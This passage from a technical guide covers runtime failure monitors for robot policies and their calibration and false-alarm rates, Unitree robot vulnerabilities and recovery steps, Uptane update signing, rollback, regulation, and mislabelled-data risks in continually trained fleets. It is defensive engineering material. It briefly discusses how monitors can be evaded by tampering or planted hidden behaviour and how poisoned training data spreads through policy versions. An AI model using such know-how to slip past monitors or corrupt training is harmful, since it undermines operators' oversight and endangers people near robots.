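5. They choose a limit q that D exceeds in only a small share α of runs. This α is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept.
6. The threshold at each moment is μₜ + qσₜ, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches it.

For example, suppose q is 1.5. If scores average 0.10 with a spread of 0.04 while the arm moves through free space, the threshold is 0.16. If they average 0.30 with a spread of 0.10 during the grasp, the threshold rises to 0.45. A score of 0.25 would trigger an alarm in free space but not during the grasp.

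Step 4 uses the worst moment because a monitor could raise a false alarm at many moments in a single run. If each of 100 moments had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of successful runs would contain at least one. Scores at neighbouring moments are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

### What the guarantee covers

With the right q, the method guarantees that the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run is at most α, provided that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This means that if all the runs were shuffled together, the new one would be statistically indistinguishable from the rest.

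Suppose the second group has 19 runs and engineers set q to the largest of their D values. A new exchangeable run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm. To keep this chance at or below α, the second group must have at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation uses no failed runs. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy the guarantee but detect only about 5% of failures.

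The limit also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. This is worse for a fleet than for a single robot because every machine uses the same threshold. With 999 runs, the true rate would usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A large fleet can collect that many runs in minutes, but someone still has to establish which ones succeeded.

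### Results on real and simulated robot arms

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it does not. A monitor that never raises an alarm therefore scores 50%.

SAFE gives every moment of a failed run the same label, although the robot may have worked correctly until the last few seconds. Park and colleagues' monitor, Hide-and-Seek, also trains on labels for whole runs, but it learns which moments indicate failure. Training pushes the highest failure score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs. It also treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure, and pushes scores after that point above those before it. In simulation, this raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with giving every moment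 in a run the same label.

Park and colleagues also tested it on an xArm 6, a single robot arm running π0.5, with four tasks that involved cubes and four that involved a toy duck, a carrot and dishes. All the failures occurred naturally. On tasks the monitor had not been trained on, it reached 91% balanced accuracy with the cubes and 97% with the other objects, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE. On familiar cube tasks, SAFE did slightly better, at 99% against 97%. The thresholds allowed false alarms in 15–25% of successful runs, which is far too many for most fleets, but where the monitor reached 97% balanced accuracy, the actual rate must have been below 6%.

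*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks, either of which can raise an alarm. One estimates risk from the current camera images. The other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions, then scores the prediction. When the researchers gave the second check actions from a different run, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, which confirms that it uses the planned actions.

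They tested ReAP on a robot with two arms, also running π0.5, in 40 runs of each of three tasks:

| Task | ReAP | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 71% | 69% (SAFE) |
| Stacking plates | 90% | 89% (FAIL-Detect) |
| Picking up cubes | 80% | 80% (FIPER) |

These balanced accuracies are too close to show that ReAP is better. About ten of the plate-stacking runs failed, so detecting one more failure would raise a method's balanced accuracy by 5 points.

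Accuracy results can differ more between papers than between monitors. Both groups tested SAFE with OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. Park and colleagues measured 82% balanced accuracy on familiar tasks, while Liu and colleagues measured 69%. One reason is that Liu and colleagues changed SAFE's training labels so that the target rose gradually during a failed run. With the original labels, they measured 80%, above ReAP's 77%, but SAFE's alarms came much later.

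Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their progress probe on a Franka arm with six tasks. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen moment after a failure gets a higher score than one from normal operation. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and a spill can happen even when the policy's actions look normal. Oddly, the AUROC for pouring was 0.84 when the probe had not been trained on that task. Neither pouring figure is reliable, because each task had only 20 runs.

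### How much warning the alarms give

An alarm after the plate has broken is useful for counting failures but not for preventing them. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the share of failures that each monitor had detected as simulated runs went on, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs:

| Monitor | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
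| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, scoring each moment separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, without extra training | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Some of these failures only began late in the run, so a monitor could not have detected them much sooner. Comparing each alarm with the start of the failure is more informative. Park and colleagues had an AI model mark those starts on video, and four researchers agreed with 91% of its marks. On average, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm 2% to 8% of the run's length before the failure began. Liu and colleagues found a lead of 8% for ReAP with OpenVLA and 5% with another VLA, π0. In a one-minute run, these leads would be about one to five seconds, enough to interrupt an action chunk.

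Those averages leave out missed failures. They also count any alarm during a failed run as correct, even if it came by chance before anything had gone wrong. For example, Diff-DAgger, an older monitor in the ReAP comparison, detected 59 of 60 failures with π0 and gave the longest warning of any method, at 12% of the run. But its balanced accuracy was 53%, so it must have raised false alarms in about 93% of successful runs.

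The time a monitor spends computing shortens the warning it can give. Liu and colleagues measured 10 milliseconds for ReAP's camera check and 14 for its prediction, in addition to the 67 the policy needs to plan. Sentinel's comparison of plans took 224 milliseconds because the policy has to plan many times. In Park and colleagues' test, a general vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per judgement and was less accurate than Hide-and-Seek, which took one millisecond.

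Liu and colleagues recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so their results do not show how many failures a stop would have prevented. Park and colleagues tested one intervention in simulation. The policy proposed several action chunks at each step, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### When conditions change

A monitor, like a learned safety filter, is least dependable when the robot's surroundings have changed, because new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs and the guarantee no longer applies. If a warehouse replaces its lamps overnight, the monitor may give successful runs higher scores the next morning and raise false alarms on every robot in the building.

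To prepare SAFE's classifier for changed conditions, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds irrelevant objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and uses the new runs to train the classifier and set its thresholds. The paper then tests the method on a Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions.

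SAFECAST improved on SAFE in changed conditions, but its results were still weak. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures detected, was 0.54 with π0, compared with 0.41 for SAFE. With a faster variant, π0-FAST, it was 0.81, compared with 0.75. About 60% of the test runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 with π0, higher than SAFECAST, and 0.77 with π0-FAST, only slightly lower. F1 is a poor measure when most runs fail, because constant alarms score well but are useless in practice. Even so, the comparison shows that these monitors are far from reliable in changed conditions.

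Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. It also helps only with changes that resemble the ones engineers thought to include. A fleet operator has an advantage because it can add successful runs from each new site to the calibration set as they come in.

New tasks also make failure detection less accurate. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68% on three LIBERO-10 tasks it had not trained on, compared with 77% in the main test, even though the researchers had set its thresholds using successful runs of those three tasks.

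### Why most alarms in a large fleet are false

Suppose a fleet makes 200,000 runs a day and 1% of them fail. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs produces 1,600 real alarms and 9,900 false ones a day, so only about 14% of the alarms are real.

In general, if a share p of runs fail, the monitor detects a share d of failures and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

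pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Laboratory tests conceal this problem because the policies in them fail so often. One of Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, with α set to 15%, gives the counts needed to work out what would happen in the fleet above:

| | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Real alarms in the test | Real alarms in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP with π0 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 94% | 20% |
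| ReAP with OpenVLA | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 75% | 3% |

With OpenVLA, the false-alarm rate was 28%, almost twice the limit α. One reason may be that ReAP applies the limit to each of its two checks separately. If each check raises false alarms in up to 15% of successful runs, together they can do so in up to 30%. Liu and colleagues point this out and add that their way of choosing thresholds gives no exact guarantee even for a single check.

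The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% for half the alarms in the example fleet to be real. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it will detect fewer failures and detect them later.

The operator can also reduce the time each false alarm takes. If a person needs a minute to look into each of the 11,500 alarms, the work takes 192 hours a day, or 24 people on eight-hour shifts. If the robot instead pauses for ten seconds and plans again, false alarms take up 27.5 robot-hours a day, which is less than 1% of the fleet's working time at one minute per run. If the score stays high, the robot can call a person or switch to a simpler controller. This approach only works when pausing is safe, which it may not be while the robot is pouring hot water.

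A slower model can check the alarms before a person does. Suppose it correctly sorts 71% of real alarms and 71% of false ones, which would match the balanced accuracy of the vision-language model in Park and colleagues' test. It would pass on about 1,140 real alarms and 2,850 false ones. The share of alarms reaching staff that are real would double to 29%, but staff would never see 460 real ones. At 2.3 seconds each, checking all 11,500 alarms would take one graphics processor about seven hours. The improvement would be smaller if both models made mistakes on the same confusing scenes.

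### Comparing software versions by their alarm rates

Although single alarms are usually false, the number of alarms can reveal a regression. Suppose the operator installs a new policy on 5% of the example fleet, and this group makes 10,000 runs a day. With the old policy, the group would average 575 alarms a day. If the new policy fails in 2% of runs instead of 1%, the average rises to 650. Chance typically moves the daily count by about 23, so an increase of 75 stands out.

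If the operator halts the rollout at 630 or more alarms, it has about an 80% chance of catching this regression on the first day and a 1% chance of stopping an update that is no worse. A single alarm would be very weak evidence, because even with the worse policy three in four alarms are false.

The comparison works because false alarms are nearly as frequent in one group as in the other, so they mostly cancel out. If the failure rate rises by Δp, the alarm rate rises by Δp(d − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here the alarm rate rises by 1% × (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.75 percentage points.

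This assumes that d and f are the same for both versions. A new policy that moves faster may succeed just as often but trigger more false alarms because its motion differs from the monitor's reference data. If f rose from 5% to about 5.8%, the operator would see the same 75 extra alarms with no additional failures. Staff can tell whether the new policy is failing more often by reviewing a random sample of alarms from each group. Among 200 alarms, they should find about 28 real ones with the old policy and 49 with a new policy that fails more often.

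The choice of monitor also matters because SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and the progress probe all use the policy's activations, and retraining the policy changes what those numbers mean. Engineers would have to refit the monitor and set new thresholds for each version. Even with 999 calibration runs, the uncertainty in each new false-alarm rate is about 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the effect they are looking for. A monitor that uses only camera images can stay the same for both versions. ReAP uses images and planned actions but not activations, and it still partly depends on the policy it learned from. When Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's runs instead of π0's, its balanced accuracy with π0 fell from 87% to 82%. With OpenVLA, it fell from 77% to 68% when they trained it on π0's runs instead.

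As with Waymo's hotfix, choosing the first machines at random would make the comparison fairer. The operator should also check how the alarms are spread across robots. If each robot makes 200 runs a day, the test group has only 50 robots, and a single robot with a smeared camera lens could produce 75 extra alarms.

Counting alarms separately for each task can reveal a narrow fault much more clearly than the group's total. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs involve picking up glasses, and the new policy fails in half of them. The group's total rises by about 74 alarms, which is noticeable but could have many explanations. Among the glass runs alone, alarms rise from about 12 to 85. But checking more counts also makes a false warning more likely. If an operator checks 50 tasks, each with a 1% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

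### Failures that produce no alarm

Monitors are weakest when a policy makes a confident mistake. If someone asks for the mug and the robot smoothly picks up the bowl, its successive plans are consistent, the scene looks familiar and the task seems to be progressing. Jiang and colleagues' policies often made this kind of mistake. A classifier trained on such failures might detect them, and a second model could compare the instruction with the object in the gripper. But Liu and colleagues found that Robometer sometimes gave high progress scores to runs that had failed.

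A robot can also do harm while completing its task. If success only requires the knife to end up in the bowl, a run in which the blade passes close to someone's hand counts as a success. That run may then enter the calibration set and cause the monitor to treat such movements as normal. Operators should label these runs as failures. They also need separate limits on force, speed and distance from people, which apply whether or not the task is going well.

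None of these methods is designed to detect deliberate manipulation. An attacker who alters the policy, its inputs or the monitor, or who plants hidden behaviour during training, may therefore be able to cause harmful movements that receive normal scores.

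## Unitree's robots and Uptane: attacks on robots and on their updates

An intruder who controls a robot's main computer can switch off its runtime monitor, alter its logs and interfere with its updates. On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre publicly disclosed a flaw that gave attackers this much control over robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of relatively cheap walking robots.

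### The Bluetooth flaw and its repair

The flaw was in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a robot to WiFi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected. They all accepted the same built-in key, so anyone nearby who knew it could pass as the owner and get root access, which is full control of the software on the robot's computer.

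The researchers called the flaw "wormable" because a compromised robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to find and take over other Unitree robots in range, with no further human action. Unlike office computers, robots can also walk into range of one another.

Unitree was slow to respond. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the Austin hackers' group AHA!, the researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates still did not fix the flaw.

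Some models may still have no fix. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists Go2 software up to version 1.1.8 and G1 software up to 1.4.4 as affected. Those are the newest versions AHA! tested, so later ones may also be affected. *PT-2025-39519*, an undated entry in Positive Technologies' database, lists no known fixed version.

The best evidence of a repair is indirect and covers only the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 for research and teaching. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a different Bluetooth attack that takes over this model. The attack needed a key specific to each robot, which suggests that the shared key from 2025 no longer worked on the G1 EDU. No published test appears to confirm a repair on the Go2, B2 or H1.

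Laflamme could get the robot-specific keys because Unitree's cloud service gave them to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Unitree handled this report much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) says the company added the missing check in July 2026, about two months after the report, and paid a bounty. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, should block the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. He demonstrated the spread with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how fast the attack would move through a warehouse.

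In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, affecting versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with no known attacks.

None of these flaws was in a learned policy, but Laflamme warned that an intruder could replace the G1's onboard AI models or disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms.

### Security assessments and known intrusions

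Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, but they considered its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave the G1 a B+, largely because one layer of its encryption, tied to the robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to break it.

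Both assessments date from the month the Bluetooth flaw became public. An overall grade is a poor guide to the risk of a takeover, because good encryption in one part of a robot does not stop an attacker from getting in through another.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries allow an attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 have a confirmed fix. The figures probably don't represent all robots, since researchers mostly study machines they can afford. Mayoral-Vilches gives affordability as a main reason for the attention to Unitree.

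Researchers, not criminals, also found most of the known ways into whole fleets. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) described how the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could reach 13 million conversations with what appeared to be all of Energize Lab's active robots. Another researcher found that anyone with the credentials from one Shark vacuum cleaner could command others in the same cloud region. SharkNinja fixed this on its servers in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

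There have been real intrusions too. In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several US cities, drove them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. In a statement carried by TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree blamed an earlier problem with its Go1 robot dog on hackers, who it said had illegally obtained the management key of a cloud service that the robots used. However, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch their cameras without logging in, which means they didn't need a stolen key.

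### Why a compromise changes the response

After an ordinary fault, the operator can usually trust the software version a robot reports, but a compromised robot can report the correct version and hash while running other software. Its recent logs are also suspect, except for records whose hashes had reached an outside organization before the compromise.

Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could also secretly disable a robot's ability to install new firmware, in which case the robot might report a successful update that never happened. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a Go2 flaw that lets an attacker attach code to a button on the controller, and the code remains there after a restart.

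According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an attacker could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's update files, then alter an update so that the robot would still accept it. The weakness appeared to affect every current Unitree model in February 2026, although there was no public method for installing such a file without the owner's knowledge. A digital signature avoids this weakness, because taking a robot apart reveals only the public key, which cannot sign a forged update.

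Clean software also doesn't keep out an attacker who still has valid keys. Unitree's cloud fix in July 2026 stopped strangers from collecting more robot keys. But anyone who already had a robot's key could still use the cloud-assisted attack on it, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). To prevent that, Unitree would have to change the keys or fix the flaw in the robot.

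### The order of recovery

1. **Isolate.** Staff first bring each robot to a safe position, using a physical switch if possible, because an attacker may control the software stop. Spain's cybersecurity agency has warned of a flaw in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog that lets someone on its network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Staff then disconnect WiFi, mobile data and Bluetooth. Switching off the building's WiFi does not stop robots from attacking each other over Bluetooth. The operator also blocks the robots' accounts on its servers and pauses all updates.
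2. **Establish trust from hardware.** Technicians copy the storage for investigators, then start from something the intruder could not have changed, such as start-up code permanently built into the processor. If the robot has nothing of this kind, they may have to replace its computer.
3. **Replace keys.** The operator cancels every key and password the intruder could have read and creates new ones on a clean computer. These include the robots' identities, WiFi passwords, staff logins and, if the intruder reached the release system, the keys that sign updates. This comes before reinstallation because the new software has to contain the new public keys. The robot receives its own new private key only once it is running trusted code, or the intruder could steal that too.
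4. **Reinstall.** Technicians overwrite everything that can hold software, including the unused slot, the motor controllers and the policy's weights. They use copies that predate the intrusion or that engineers have rebuilt from checked sources. If the attacker may have poisoned the training data, a clean copy of the policy is not enough.
5. **Readmit.** A few robots return first, away from any that technicians have not yet cleaned. The servers accept only the new keys. Staff watch the robots' network traffic from a separate device, which can reveal connections that the robots do not report.

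Speed matters most in the first step. If each compromised robot took over one more every ten minutes, one robot would become 64 within an hour. An operator who isolated only the suspicious-looking robots would fall behind the spread, so isolating the whole site is safer. The later steps are slow because they need people. At 45 minutes per robot, five technicians would need 30 hours for 200 robots.

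A security chip can make the second step faster and more reliable. As the robot starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it, and the chip combines the measurements in a hash chain, like the one that protects logs:

mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁, H(sₙ))

Here sₙ is the nth piece of software and mₙ is the value in the chip. The operator sends the robot a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. If the final value differs from the expected one, the robot started with different software.

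This procedure, called remote attestation, covers only what the robot loaded at start-up, so an intruder who breaks in later can leave the value unchanged. Technicians therefore need to restart the robot in isolation before they check it. The measurements must include the policy's weights as well as the operating system.

### How Uptane works

Uptane is a security design for vehicle updates that assumes attackers will sometimes steal keys. It limits the damage by dividing authority among several signing roles, each with its own keys. It became a formal standard in 2019, and the latest version, 2.1.0, dates from June 2023, according to Uptane's public repository.

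The maker runs two repositories. The image repository holds every approved software file (an "image") with signed information about it. The director decides which of those files each vehicle should install. Each repository has four roles:

- Root lists the valid keys for all the roles, and the maker uses it to cancel a stolen key.
- Targets signs the names, sizes and hashes of the software files.
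- Snapshot signs a list of the current information files, so an attacker cannot combine old and new ones.
- Timestamp signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest, so an attacker cannot hide new releases for long.

The director's targets key has to be online because the director signs instructions for individual vehicles all day. The image repository's targets key can stay offline, for example on a small device in a safe, because the maker needs it only to sign a new release. The root keys stay offline too.

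An update to a robot's policy would go as follows.

1. Engineers approve the policy and sign its hash with the offline targets key. A supplier can sign its own part, as in the Uptane standard's example of new software for a brake controller. The maker adds information about which other parts the new software needs or conflicts with.
2. The robot sends the director a signed list of the software on each of its computers.
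3. The director chooses a compatible set of files and signs instructions for that robot.
4. The robot downloads the signed information from both repositories. It checks the signatures and expiry dates, and rejects any information older than what it already has.
5. It checks that both repositories give the same size, hash and hardware type for each file.
6. It downloads the files, checks their hashes and installs them, then reports the result to the director.

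In step 3, the director can also prevent version skew by sending a policy and its matching motor firmware together. Like a start-up check, Uptane cannot detect a badly trained policy or one that an intruder altered before engineers signed it.

Robot makers can use Uptane without building it themselves. Toradex, which sells small computers for machines, includes it in a commercial update service and lets customers keep their signing keys offline.

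### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

The results depend on which keys the attacker has. This table assumes that the robot's computers make all the checks above.

| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One robot's own key | Send false reports about that robot |
| The director's online keys | Withhold updates, or send approved software in a harmful combination |
| Every online key in both repositories | The same, but still no malicious software |
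| The image repository's targets key only | Sign malicious software, which the director will not select |
| The director's online keys and the image repository's targets, snapshot and timestamp keys | Install malicious software on every robot |
| The root keys of one repository | Replace that repository's other keys, but still need the other repository to install malicious software |

As the third row shows, the main benefit of offline keys is that someone who breaks into all the maker's servers still cannot create an update the robots will accept. The risk in the second row is more serious for robots than it may seem, because an attacker could deliberately pair a policy with approved motor firmware that misreads its commands.

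The maker can also require several signatures for one role. If each of three keys has an independent 1% chance of theft, requiring any two reduces the chance of a forgery from 1% to about 0.03%. This benefit mostly disappears if all three keys are kept in the same safe.

Small computers are the weak point because many can check only the director's signature. An attacker with the director's targets key and access to the machine's internal wiring could therefore install malicious software on them. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* adds that such a computer has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key", because it does not process the root information. Motor and safety controllers on robots are often this small. If the director's key were stolen, technicians might have to visit each robot and reinstall the software on those controllers by cable.

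For larger computers, the maker cancels stolen keys by publishing new root information, signed with both the old and the new root keys. A robot that has been offline can follow the chain of signatures to the current keys. The Uptane reference software includes demonstrations of attacks with a stolen director key and attacks with both repositories compromised. Operators could adapt these for rehearsals.

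### Rolling back without allowing forced downgrades

An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so an attacker who could get a robot to install it could then exploit the hole. To prevent this, the robot keeps a version counter and refuses any release with a lower number. But this also stops an operator from returning to an older, safer policy.

An operator can still roll back by signing the old policy again under a higher release number. Suppose policy A went out as release 41 and policy B, which sometimes makes robots hit glass doors, as release 42. The operator packages A's weights as release 43 and signs them. Robots accept 43 because it is higher than 42, and they still refuse the original 41. Investigators can tell from the hash of the weights in the forensic log that release 43 contains the old policy.

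The operator should roll back only the policy. If release 41 also contained an old operating system, signing the whole package again would bring back that system's security holes. The operator should instead combine A's weights with the current system and test them together, because A may never have run on it. Doing this is much easier if the policy and the operating system have separate packages and counters.

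Signing takes time when the key is in a safe and two people must approve its use. An operator can avoid this delay by signing a return package with every release. When it releases B as version 42, it also signs A as version 43 and keeps that package in reserve. If B works well, the next new policy becomes version 44. The return package needs an expiry date, and the operator should cancel the package if someone finds a security problem in A.

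Uptane also allows a faster rollback method. Its optional release counter only has to be equal to or higher than the previous one, so the maker can give A and B the same number and the director can switch robots between them immediately. The maker raises the number only when an older release becomes unsafe to run. However, someone who steals the director's key can also send robots back to any release with the same number, so signing each return separately is safer where an old policy could injure someone.

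The robot should also raise its stored counter only after the new release has been shown to work. If the counter rises during installation and the new release then fails to start, the robot will reject the old version in its other slot and may need a technician.

### UN Regulation 155 and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles, alongside the update rules in Regulation 156. Vehicle makers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must monitor for attacks, respond within a reasonable time and be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks using data from the vehicles. At least once a year, they must report the results of their monitoring to the approval authority. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. It does not require Uptane or any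 other particular design, and it does not cover warehouse robots or drones.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that contain software and connect to a network, including most commercial robots. It excludes vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products and products made exclusively for defence or national security. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products that makers sold before then. A maker must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA:

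| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The maker must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If an intruder put malicious code into a maker's update channel, these duties would probably apply even before any robot installed it.

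A flaw that researchers demonstrate only on their own robots does not have to be reported, because the law requires reliable evidence of malicious use. On the public evidence, the Go2 flaw of October 2026 would therefore not have required a report. The duty to report falls on the maker, so an operator that discovers an intrusion needs to tell the maker quickly.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. In 2025, Unitree told researchers that a fix for a remote takeover might take years. A maker selling robots in the EU would find it hard to justify that answer under the new requirements.

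## AgiBot's continually trained fleet: finding a safe version to return to

A valid signature shows who released a policy, but not whether its training data was sound. This matters most in a fleet that keeps learning from its own work, because one bad batch of data can influence every later version. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fleet at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, where sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy that a central computer retrained while they worked. The paper reports no accident but describes the update process in enough detail to show why rollback would be difficult.

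### How the fleet learns

The researchers started with π0.5, the widely used VLA from earlier sections. They trained it to imitate 336.6 hours of human demonstrations, which produced a reference policy. They then trained it further on 652.5 hours of recordings, which added earlier robot runs and sessions in which people deliberately explored failures. After that the robots went to work, and the following cycle repeated:

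1. Each robot attempts its task with the current policy, and a person takes over when it needs correcting.
2. The robot uploads the whole attempt, which carries a label of success or failure. The recording typically becomes available for training 41 seconds later.
3. The central computer trains the policy on a mixture of about half old and half new recordings.
4. After every 50 training steps, it sends the new policy to all the robots. They typically have it 38 seconds later and switch to it between attempts.

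The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards, in this case 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. Making tea takes several minutes, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which movements helped. To fill that gap, a separate network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), roughly the chance of eventual success if the robot carries out action chunk a in situation s. The critic learns by working backwards from the end of each attempt, valuing each chunk at any reward it earned plus an estimate for the situation it led to. That estimate comes from the critic's scores for the recorded actions in similar situations. The algorithm uses a score near the top of their range, or a lower one if the scores are widely spread.

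The policy then moves towards

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π_β is the reference policy, which stays frozen, and λ controls how far the new policy may depart from it. Actions with high critic scores become more likely.

The eight tasks were four kinds of grocery restocking, making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails, and packing shoes. The work with live updates lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings.

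| Policy | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| After training on stored recordings | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| After learning at work | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The long tasks give credit for each completed step, so 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the drinks were finished.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. Their published algorithm also sends each newly trained version to the robots without testing it first. That is acceptable in an experiment with people ready to intervene, but an unattended fleet would need a test before each release.

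### How bad data gets in

AGIBOT's own summary, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents learning from failures and partial progress as an advantage over copying only good runs. It probably is, but it makes correct labels very important. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that operators of the 96-robot fleet from earlier sections labelled 9,834 attempts in one day. That fleet imitates only successful runs, so a failure mislabelled as a success would become an example to copy. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 98 attempts would be mislabelled. Scattered mistakes might do little harm, but an operator who makes the same mistake all day can teach the whole fleet a bad habit.

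Retraining can also make a policy worse even when the data contains no mistakes. When only eight robots contributed experience, the retrained policies for stool assembly and phone packaging did worse than the policies they started from. In a test with 16 robots, updating the policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, while updating it every 100 steps gave 75.0%.

Frequent updates also let many versions inherit a fault before anyone notices it. Waymo decided on its school-bus repair 38 days after the first known event. A fleet with hourly updates would produce 912 versions in that time.

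### Five versions and one bad batch

Suppose robots restock supermarket freezers. Each new version of their policy starts from the previous version's weights and trains on a new batch of recordings, which is added to a shared dataset. While labelling batch B, an operator accepts runs in which the robot shuts the freezer door without waiting for a customer to move away. Nobody notices the fault until version 5 is running in a busy shop and a door hits someone's arm.

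| Version | Trained from | New data | Test score | Exposed to batch B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference policy | A | 88% | No |
| 2 | Version 1 | B, with wrong labels | 90% | Yes, directly |
| 3 | Version 2 | C | 93% | Yes, by inheritance |
| 4 | Version 3 | D | 95% | Yes, by inheritance |
| 5 | Version 4 | E | 95% | Yes, by inheritance |

The lineage records make versions 2 to 5 suspect, which leaves version 1 as the newest candidate. Without those records, version 4 would look like the obvious choice. It has the joint highest score and no known accidents, but only because none of its tests included a person near the door.

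Deleting batch B from the store before training version 5 would not have kept B from affecting it, because version 5 started from weights already trained on B. This is a particular risk in fleets like the 96-robot one, which trains on a rolling window of recent experience. Bad recordings eventually drop out of the window, but their effect on the weights can remain.

The records show which versions were exposed to the batch, but engineers still have to establish whether it caused the fault. They can test every version with a dummy arm in the doorway. If version 1 waits and version 2 doesn't, batch B is the likely cause. If version 1 also shuts the door, the flaw is older and engineers have to search further back.

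Returning to version 1 lowers performance by seven percentage points, so managers may press to run version 4 with a ban on freezer work. This is risky because nobody yet knows what else the operator mislabelled. The same habit might have affected cupboard doors or trolleys.

### What to retrain after restoring the robots

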